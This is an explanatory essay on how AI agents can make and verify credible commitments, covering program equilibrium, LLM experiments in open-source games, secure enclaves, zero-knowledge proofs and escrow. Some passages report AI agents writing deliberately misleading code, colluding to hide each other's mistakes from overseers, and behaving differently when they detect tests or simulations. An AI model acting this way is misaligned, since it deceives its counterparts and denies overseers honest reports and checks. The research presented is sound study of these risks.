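A commitment can influence only someone who learns of it, so an agent might choose not to learn what others have committed to. If A cannot find out that B has locked in a high demand, B gains less by locking it in. But B may avoid learning about A's commitments for the same reason, and the two may then unknowingly make incompatible commitments. Better communication therefore does not guarantee fewer of these conflicts if the agents can choose not to listen.

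In the model, every commitment is fully credible and neither agent has private information. Reputation and the choices of the humans who develop the AIs are left out. DiGiovanni accepts that real commitments will often be less than fully credible but doubts that this changes which remedies are most promising. That may be too optimistic, because each remedy depends on one agent believing something about how the other will behave.

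### Avoiding the collision or making it cheaper

The obvious remedy is a conditional commitment, such as a demand for 60% that lapses if the other side has made an incompatible demand. This requires each side to verify the other's commitment in time. But if B knows that A will withdraw whenever B commits, B can safely commit to demanding everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs might foresee this and keep their commitments unconditional. More elaborate conditions could help if the programs can read each other's code.

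Another approach is to let the two sides bargain as before but reduce the damage if they fail. A surrogate goal can do this by giving threats a harmless target. Suppose a blackmailer might threaten a hospital's AI agent with deleting patient records. Before any negotiation, the hospital could build the agent to treat the loss of a certain worthless file as equally bad. The blackmailer could then threaten that file instead if deleting it were easier or less risky. If the agent refused and the blackmailer carried out the threat, no patient would lose anything.

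For this to work, the agent must be as likely to give in to a threat against the file as to one against the records, and the blackmailer must believe that it is. The hospital must not bargain harder just because the file is worthless. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea the Center traces to a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if this holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. The parties do not have to agree on which division is fair.

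Another kind is a renegotiation program, which bargains as it otherwise would but offers a less destructive outcome if the talks fail. In the Center's example, two AIs disagree about what values to give a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and without renegotiation the second would set off a doomsday device. With it, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to seize control without using a doomsday device. Both programs have to propose the same alternative, and each side has to verify that the other's program will accept it.

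The hardest requirement is that making conflict less damaging must not lead to higher demands. In the game above, suppose an improvement cuts the loss from a collision from 5 to 1.

| | Chance that each side locks in | Chance of collision | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision costs 5 | 1/11 | 1/121 | 0.455 |
| Collision costs 1, behaviour unchanged | 1/11 | 1/121 | 0.488 |
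| Collision costs 1, behaviour adjusts | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.333 |

Both sides benefit if they behave as before. But if they adjust to the smaller loss from a collision, each locks in more often, and both end up worse off than when the loss was 5.

DiGiovanni and others (2024) propose that a party accept only fallback outcomes that are no better for the other side than giving in completely. Without this rule, if the fallback were worth 0.2 to each side, locking in would always be better than giving in, which yields 0. A fallback of −1 satisfies the rule, but demands can still rise if both sides expect it, as the table shows. The Center therefore thinks a party may refuse to take part unless it can see that the other's demands don't depend on the improvement. How to define this condition, let alone check it, remains an open question.

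The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers may accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could never adopt one. The Center's researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas.

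### Do threats and cooperation need different devices?

Leskelä thinks that simple devices suit threats, while cooperation needs richer commitments that the other side helps to verify. Part of this evidence fits that view. A sensor connected to a missile can carry out the threat "if you attack, we will fire", but the remedies for incompatible demands require each side to examine the other's program and rely on what it finds.

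The target of a threat can benefit from helping to verify it, so her argument's other assumption, that the target has little reason to help, is only partly true. Suppose the target in the threat game thinks there is an even chance that the threatener has bound itself. The target loses 1 if it gives in and an average of 1 if it refuses. If it could find out before choosing, it would give in only to a real commitment, and its average loss would be 0.5. Governments collect intelligence about enemy weapons for the same reason.

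But if the threatener knew that the target would find out, it would bind itself every time, and the target would always lose 1. If the target were known to refuse without looking, the threatener would gain nothing by binding itself, so the target would lose nothing. A reputation for ignoring threats is therefore useful, but few governments could convince an enemy that they would ignore a nuclear threat.

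Simple devices are also less transparent than they seem. Perimeter had a fairly simple trigger, but outsiders knew little about it, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to keep the details of any successor secret. A simple trigger can also respond to the wrong event. Leskelä mentions that unforeseen details such as unusual weather nearly caused mistaken launches during the Cold War.

Simple devices such as a deposit or an exchange's automatic trading halt can support some kinds of cooperation too, but only if all the parties accept whoever holds the money or controls the switch. Two rival states, or two AI systems with no authority above them, would have to build that trust into the agreement. A promise to limit how fast each side improves its AI, for example, would need definitions, exceptions and regular inspections, which a sensor and a switch can't provide.

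## Can programs that read each other's code trust each other?

A program can contain far more conditions than a sensor and a switch, and another program can read it before either acts. Game theorists study this through program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the others' source code and then chooses its player's action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the best-known example in the 1980s.

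### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise it defects. If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. The table shows what happens if one player submits something else.

| Program the player submits | What the other program does | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
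| Tennenholtz's program | Cooperates | 3 |
| One that always defects | Defects | 1 |
| One that always cooperates | Defects | 0 |

In the ordinary game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. In the program game, a player can defect only by submitting a different program, which the other program detects before it acts. The other program then defects too, so the player who switched gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperation holds even without reputations, a court or future dealings.

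Schelling noted that when two players move at the same time, both need enforceable promises, and Tennenholtz's program provides these safely. A player bound to cooperate unconditionally could get 0, but a player who submits this program gets at least 1, because the program cooperates only with a copy of itself.

Human institutions can partly imitate programs that read each other's code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, note that one company can read another's bylaws. However, people must still apply those bylaws, and they may interpret them differently from the company that read them.

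The weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it compares text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment, a note that the computer ignores, to one copy. The two programs still behave identically, but their texts no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1.

Two companies that wrote their programs independently would almost certainly have this problem. A program could include a list of other programs to accept, but its author would have to think of them all in advance. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

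### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Vladimir Slepnev showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both cooperating and both defecting would be consistent with that rule.

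Löb's theorem applies to proof systems strong enough to describe arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Systems don't automatically meet this condition, because they generally can't prove that their own proofs are reliable.

For two FairBots, let A be the statement "the first program cooperates" and B the statement "the second program cooperates". The argument has five steps.

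1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
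5. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do rather than how they are written, so adding a comment makes no difference. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

Critch and colleagues describe a variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, and both players get 1, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The five steps work equally well with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect.

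FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so its player earns 3 when defecting would have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also tests whether the other program would defect against one that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

A real program cannot search forever, so Critch and colleagues limit the length of the proofs it considers. A program can do badly if this limit is too low. If their generous program considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it cannot even prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof.

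Critch and colleagues' programs also search for proofs inefficiently, by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^20 strings that are ten characters long. Practical proof software searches much more efficiently, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for it too.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could avoid proofs by running the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

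In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to stop the regress. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

Suppose that both players submit this program with ε set at 0.05. Each new run then has a 5% chance of ending at once, so a chain of simulations contains 20 runs on average and has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100. The last run ends in cooperation, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players always cooperate.

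A program that always defects would do badly against Oesterheld's. It would get 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 with probability 0.95, or 1.2 on average.

Defecting occasionally doesn't help a player either. Each defection against a cooperator gains the player 2. But a program that defects 1% of the time also defects in 1% of simulations, and the player loses 3 whenever the other program copies a simulated defection. Oesterheld's program simulates with probability 1 − ε, so defecting brings no net gain if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which means ε must be no more than one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds for a game in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 5.

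The table compares the programs.

| Program | With a copy that has an added comment | With one that always cooperates | With one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

Oesterheld also showed that FairBot, a slightly relaxed PrudentBot, and his own program all cooperate with one another, but that Tennenholtz's program cooperates with none of them. Two developers could therefore choose quite different methods and still reach an agreement.

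Simulation becomes harder with three players because each program has two others to run. With ε at 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Ten levels down, there would be about 600 simulations at once, and the process might never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to draw a level, then simulates the others only at lower levels. At the lowest level, every program acts without simulating anything.

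Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent would be simpler, but it can make it hard to tell who is to blame. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may be punishing player 3, which it saw defect in its own simulation. Player 1 needs to know which, because punishing the wrong player would not deter the one responsible.

### Many possible bargains

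Tennenholtz proved a result that applies well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs can sustain any outcome that the players could produce by acting independently, provided that each player gets at least the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this guaranteed minimum is 1, since a player who defects never gets less.

This is a strong argument that machines could commit better than people, but it doesn't show which outcome they will commit to. Instead of both cooperating fully, two players could agree that the first always cooperates and the second does so only half the time. The first would then get 1.5 on average and the second 4. Each program could check for the exact program it expects and defect against any other. Neither player would gain by switching programs, because the other would then defect and leave it with at most 1.

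The first player would prefer the reverse arrangement. If each player submits the program that would give it 4, neither program is the one the other checks for. Both defect and get 1, the same kind of failure that incompatible commitments cause elsewhere. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so players who expect each other to defect may still both do so.

Readable code does not settle who wins a threat game either, because it can make a refusal to give in as believable as the threat. If the threatener's program punishes every refusal, the target does best to submit a program that gives in. But if the target's program refuses every demand, the threatener does best to submit a program that drops the threat. Both pairs of programs are equilibria.

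### What language models write

For a long time, research on program games consisted mainly of theorems about programs that people had designed. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs.

The researchers first gave the models 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

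In the main experiment, two agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in up to ten matches of ten rounds each. Between matches, each agent could study its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. The new program could also read the opponent's current program during the match.

The researchers gave the agents one of three goals. Some only had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. The rest could mislead the opponent whenever it helped them. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a more complex Coin Game, in which taking a coin of the opponent's colour earns a point but makes the opponent lose two.

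All three types scored highest against the cooperative agents, so the other two types did exploit them, but only moderately. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. According to GPT-4o, a second model used to classify the programs, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents tried most often to exploit it and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code.

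In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to write a program that predicted its opponent's next step. It meant to hide the prediction behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and to give the working parts dull names. The finished program left out the decoy, so a careful reader could have seen that it tested each move against the opponent's likely reply. A better programmer might have hidden this more successfully. Even on ordinary programs that weren't written to mislead, the best language model was wrong about one time in eight.

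The agents adapted to each other throughout. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first match as ignoring the opponent's earlier code. In the Coin Game, the programs mostly grew more complex, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many turned into versions of tit for tat.

These simpler programs relied mainly on the opponent's past moves and read its code much less after the first match. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary reciprocity, which people can also manage, rather than from reading code.

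Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In ten runs of 20 rounds each, pairs of agents wrote their programs without consulting each other. They cooperated on 85.5% of moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, an agent cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

This looks like a sturdier version of Tennenholtz's program, but the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat if the code was hard to judge. Two programs that followed only those suggestions would cooperate without reading each other's code. Neither experiment had a comparison group whose programs couldn't read code, so we can't tell how much the reading contributed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to settle on cooperation,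 so transparency is not always enough.

### Seeing only part of a program

Two companies that negotiate through AI agents would probably not show each other all of their agents' code. Clifton asked how program equilibrium could help when players can see only part of each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

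In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities instead of the other program's text. It might learn, for instance, that there is a 70% chance its opponent is one it would cooperate with. Each program also has a level of caution. At 0.6, it would cooperate in this case, but at 0.8 it would defect.

Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, including a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, and then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

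With full transparency, there were equilibria with complete cooperation, partial cooperation and complete defection, but every simulated population ended in complete cooperation. This is encouraging for the problem of choosing an outcome, although none of the eight programs demanded an unequal division like the 4 and 1.5 above.

When programs were partly transparent to each other, cooperation became possible only at a sharp threshold of transparency. The researchers used two signals, one for how similarly two programs behave and one for how similar their code is. With caution at 0.8 and the behaviour signal, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14 for the behaviour signal and 0.07 for the code signal, while programs that required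 certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

A little extra openness could therefore make a large difference, but the exact thresholds are specific to this set of eight programs. The players also knew all eight in advance, whereas a real agent may face a program nobody anticipated. The results for two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still supported cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

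A theorem in the same paper shows when partial access is useless. A player has an undetectable deviation if it can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. If both players can always switch to any action this way, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing. If one side can test the other's agent only on certain inputs, the agent's owner can change how it behaves on all other inputs without being detected. Tests can then deter bad faith only if the agent cannot tell them from real dealings, but many language models can now often tell the difference.

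Cooperation between programs can also harm people. Suppose a company uses two AI agents to check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's mistakes. The agents can then face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which staying silent counts as cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues call this cooperation collusion and warn that greater transparency between the agents could make it easier to sustain. As motivation for their model, they mention reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, but the incident does not test the model.

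An overseer may therefore want to limit what such agents can learn about each other. But those limits would also make it harder for agents working for different owners to reach honest bargains.

### From short programs to neural networks

FairBot fits in a few lines, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck". An agent given another's weights could still be unable to predict from them what the other would do. Two networks can also behave alike with very different weights.

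Tennenholtz's method requires the least understanding of the other program, since a computer can easily check whether two files are identical. Two copies of one model would pass if they also had the same instructions, which are part of the program. But an agent that buys steel and an agent that sells it would normally have different instructions, so their owners would have to agree on one set covering both roles. Those instructions would also have to make the agents cooperate, because identical models don't do so automatically. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, groups of GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering the expensive dish.

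Proofs are much harder to obtain. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. No general procedure can decide how every program will behave, though proofs about particular programs are often possible. AI may make such proofs easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues used language models to write most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind their results. However, the programs in those proofs are tiny compared with a neural network.

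A program can simulate a network without understanding it, but it needs the other side's weights, which leading companies keep secret. Oesterheld's method could also require running a large model many times. And a network that recognised simulations, as many models recognise tests, might cooperate in all of them and defect in the real game.

An AI agent could instead write a short program to make the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. Lin and colleagues propose a similar approach in which language models read and improve the code. They tested it on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where there is less reason to cheat than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

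This seems the most promising way to use program equilibrium today. It suits decisions that a short program can cover, such as when to release a payment or how to answer a price cut. A long treaty negotiation would involve too many unforeseen situations for such a program. If the program called a language model to handle them, its behaviour would again depend on a network that the other side cannot read.

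The method mainly helps when both sides use machines, because a person can read an AI agent's short program but the program cannot read the person's intentions. People who want the full benefit have to submit their own programs to bargain for them, and must trust that those programs express what they want.

### From code to action

In the theory, a program's output is the player's action, but in practice the program may not control the action. Clifton calls this a "credibility gap" in his agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, where he gives the example of two button-pressing robots.

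Suppose both robots display Tennenholtz's program, but one has a hidden override that presses "defect". The texts match, so the other robot cooperates, and the robot with the override gets 5 instead of 3. The override is an undetectable deviation, and if both owners can install one, the robots face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma again.

An inspection can deter cheating even if it sometimes misses an override. Suppose it exposes an override with probability *m* before the other robot acts, and the other robot then defects. A cheating robot gets 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 5 − 4*m*, on average. An honest robot gets 3, so the inspection has to succeed at least half the time to remove the gain from cheating. The more profitable cheating is, the more reliable the inspection has to be.

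The inspector would also have to make sure that nobody changed the program after the other side read it, and that the program received true information. A program that pays when goods arrive will break its owner's promise if the owner feeds it a false report that they never came. Clifton suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help solve these problems. A company might use one to prove what its agent will do without handing over the agent.

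## Can an AI's commitments be verified in practice?

Engineers have built several tools that let one party check another's software without reading or understanding all of it. To compare them, suppose a bicycle maker's AI agent is buying 1,000 gearboxes from a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent offers to reveal the supplier's costs, which are $70 a gearbox, so that the two agents can look for a cheaper design. In return, the buyer's agent promises to pay $100,000 on delivery and not to use the cost figures for anything else.

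The second promise is much harder to check. Both sides will know whether the money arrived. But the bicycle maker could use the cost figures a year later, by refusing to pay more than $75 for the same gearbox, and the supplier might never find out why.

### Attestation from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation. The supplier can check the signature against the chipmaker's records and compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined. The fingerprint can also cover a language model's weights.

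An attestation would show the supplier which model and instructions the buyer's agent was running. It would also rule out a hidden override inside the sealed program, making the agent more likely to act as its code specifies. But it would not show what the model will choose, since sealing its weights in a chip makes them no easier to interpret. The supplier gets a stronger guarantee if the model only negotiates and a short sealed program with a fixed rule controls the payment.

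This protection slows a well-configured machine only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that it reduced the amount of text Nvidia's H100 chips could process by 4–8%. On ordinary processors, the reduction was under 10% and replies took up to 20% longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by the vendor Confidential.ai, put the reduction on the newer B200 chips at about 1–3% with the right settings, but 30–40% with standard software.

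However, the hardware has weaknesses. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. Someone with these keys can run AI programs with no protection and still present valid-looking attestations. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the method is cheap and defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

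The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it remains a risk when the party making the promise owns it. If the bicycle maker runs its agent in its own building, it has both the access and the motive. Using a cloud company's machine would be safer, but the supplier would then have to trust the cloud company not to help the bicycle maker cheat.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose dividing a valuable secret among several providers, so that several of them would have to cooperate to steal it. Suppose each dishonest provider has an independent 10% chance of exposing the theft, and exposure costs every provider involved $1 million. By their formula, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to about $111,000. If a theft needs five providers, the limit rises to about $3.5 million, because the thieves must share the gain and are more likely to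 be caught.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier would not need to trust a chip or its owner. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method in which a company publishes a fingerprint of its model and attaches a proof to each output. The proof shows that the model with that fingerprint produced the output, without revealing anything about the model's weights.

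However, such a proof covers only a calculation that has already happened. The supplier would know that a particular model wrote "we will pay on delivery", but not whether the same model would later release the money. The proof also would not stop the bicycle maker from copying the cost figures and giving them to another program that produces no proofs.

These proofs also take much longer to make than attestations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Making one proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. If each of twenty messages from the buyer's agent needed one such proof, making them all would take more than two hours.

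The same paper describes a much faster method, whose proof takes about six milliseconds to prepare and twelve to check. It opens the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and includes some of the model's weights. Disclosing them may be acceptable if the weights are already public, but a company that keeps its model secret may object.

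Other researchers are trying to make full proofs practical for larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by layer, so that many machines can prove different layers at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes a design for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. In this design, neither the size of the proof nor the time to check it grows with the model. A short payment rule needs far less computation than any language model, so proving it should also take much less computation.

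### Money that somebody else holds

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and pays the seller after delivery. A smart contract replaces the third party with a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it. If the bicycle maker puts $100,000 into such a contract, the supplier doesn't have to predict whether the buyer's agent will choose to pay, because the agent no longer controls the money.

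A program on a blockchain cannot observe a warehouse, so the contract still depends on a carrier or a sensor to report that the gearboxes have arrived. If the carrier reports the delivery of a box that turns out to hold bricks, the contract pays anyway. It binds the buyer only as far as it holds the assets and receives accurate data about the events.

Escrow is poorly suited to the promise about cost figures. The bicycle maker could add a deposit that it would lose for misusing them. But suppose misuse would save it $30,000 in the next negotiation, and the supplier could prove misuse only 10% of the time. The deposit would have to be at least $300,000, three times the value of the order, to remove the gain.

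The main cost of escrow is losing the use of the money while it is held. At an interest rate of 6%, tying up $100,000 for sixty days costs about $1,000. Tying up $300,000 for as long as the cost figures remained useful would cost $18,000 a year.

### Agents with a known owner

If the bicycle maker breaks its word and there is no deposit, the supplier can go to court, but it has to show that the agent acted for the bicycle maker. A signed mandate can be the evidence for this. For example, the company might sign a statement that its agent may spend up to $120,000 on gearboxes before the end of March, and the supplier's software could check the signature almost instantly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) gives the example of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which separates a buyer's signed authorisation from the payment.

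A mandate proves authority, but not that the company has the money or will respect the supplier's secrets. To judge those, the supplier may rely on the company's record and assets. Xie works out that if the owner can replace the agent's identity, a bad record can cost the owner at most the value of the lost reputation or the price of a new identity, whichever is lower. If a good record is worth $50,000 but a new account costs $500, the record cannot secure a promise that the owner could make $1,000 by breaking.

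Liability gives the owner of an AI agent a reason to choose and supervise it carefully. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information about refunds that its website chatbot had given a customer. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer knew which company to blame, but that may not be clear when two unknown agents interact online.

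A company that runs every agent involved can impose its own controls, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). Companies that share a platform need agreed rules, and on the open internet no single authority governs all the agents. The report lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. For now, the supplier would be safer on a platform that both companies had joined under their own names.

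### How a program can prove that it has forgotten

Deposits and lawsuits deter misuse of the cost figures only if someone would discover it. The supplier would be safer if the bicycle maker no longer had the figures. Even a completely sincere human negotiator cannot offer this, because people cannot choose to forget a number. Nor could anyone inspect her memory or show that she hadn't written the figures down.

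Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof that it has done so. They argue that secure hardware could do the same for AI agents. In the gearbox example, it would work like this:

1. Both companies examine a program that will host the negotiation. It has no way to store or send anything except a final agreement.
2. The program starts in a sealed environment, and both companies check the attestation.
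3. Each company sends in its own agent. The supplier also sends its cost figures, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
4. The agents negotiate. If they reach a deal, the program releases its terms, and otherwise it releases nothing.
5. The program deletes everything else.

The bicycle maker's agent can use the figures to judge the deal, but the company never receives them. Stephenson and colleagues call this an "ironclad NDA", after the nondisclosure agreements that companies sign before sharing secrets. Under an ordinary agreement, the supplier must detect misuse, collect evidence and sue, whereas the sealed program prevents the misuse. This arrangement works only if no person sees the figures on the way, because a person could not prove that she had forgotten them.

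The result of the negotiation can reveal the supplier's secret. If the agents always set the price at cost plus 40%, the bicycle maker can divide a price of $98 by 1.4 to find that the cost is $70. Even a failed negotiation suggests that the supplier's cost was higher than the buyer had hoped. Rounding the price would hide the exact cost, but any useful agreement still reveals something about it.

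An AI agent that could credibly forget what it had seen would allow some bargains that are otherwise very difficult. An inventor may need to explain an idea to sell it, but a buyer who understands the idea no longer needs to pay for it. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the buyer's agent inspect the invention in the sealed environment. The program then either releases the invention and the payment together or deletes the session.

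Schlegel and Sun apply the same reasoning to wars caused by private information. Two states could avoid such a war by showing each other their weapons, but the weaker side might then lose the advantage of surprise. If each sent an inspector who would provably forget the details, they could agree on the likely result of a war without giving away their plans. The inspectors would have to be AI agents, and both states would have to trust the same hardware. Rival states would find that trust much harder to establish than two companies would.

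Forgetting can also benefit the party that forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shop can sell a customer one item today and another tomorrow. The customer values an item the same on both days, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers its customers will charge more tomorrow to anyone who buys today, so some customers don't buy today.

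| | Shop remembers | Shop forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Price today | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Price tomorrow | 0.6 for those who bought, 0.3 for others | 0.5 |
| Who buys today | Customers with values of at least 0.6 | Customers with values of at least 0.5 |
| Shop's average revenue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Customer's average gain | 0.325 | 0.25 |

The shop earns more if it can prove that it forgets, because forgetting commits it to one price. The last row, derived from the same prices, shows that this leaves customers worse off.

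Forgetting can weaken threats too. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will offer more. If all the owners provably forgot what the gang had done, the gang would gain nothing from another killing. If only one owner forgot, he would still be in danger, because the others would hear about his killing.

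### Do agents respond to the evidence?

A proof of safety is useful only if the other agent responds to it sensibly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act as sellers of inventions. They varied what each seller read about its surroundings, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the invention the seller revealed.

| What the seller's agent read | Average disclosure |
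|---|---|
| It was not in a sealed environment | 0.30 |
| It was in a sealed environment, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| The same claim, and the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed. A successful attestation raised disclosure in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 0.24 to 0.64. But GPT-4o revealed about 71% less than it had when the claim came without proof. On average, the claim without proof raised disclosure almost as much as the claim with proof, so a dishonest buyer could have gained most of the benefit by lying.

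The attestations were simulated, and a model might reveal little for reasons other than distrust. Even so, a company should probably not leave this judgement to a language model. Ordinary software can reliably check a signature and could withhold the cost figures from the supplier's agent until the check succeeds.

### A seller that proves its restraint

The supplier may also need to prove that its agent will keep a promise. The agent could estimate the most the bicycle maker would pay and promise to charge less. In Xie's model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the estimated value. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and refuses any price that would leave the buyer too small a share.

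Suppose both sides set the share at 20%. The seller's agent estimates that each gearbox is worth $125 to the buyer, so it asks for $100. The buyer's agent estimates the value at $115 and will pay at most $92. They fail to trade, even though they use the same standard of fairness and the seller has kept its promise. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help, because the two estimates would still differ.

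Evidence can settle only the question it covers. Xie distinguishes four kinds of evidence: what the principal authorised, which data the agent used, whether it followed the promised rule, and what happened afterwards. Verifying a claim about a price may require the first three. If the evidence covers 90% of what matters for each of them, it covers only about 73% of the whole claim (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

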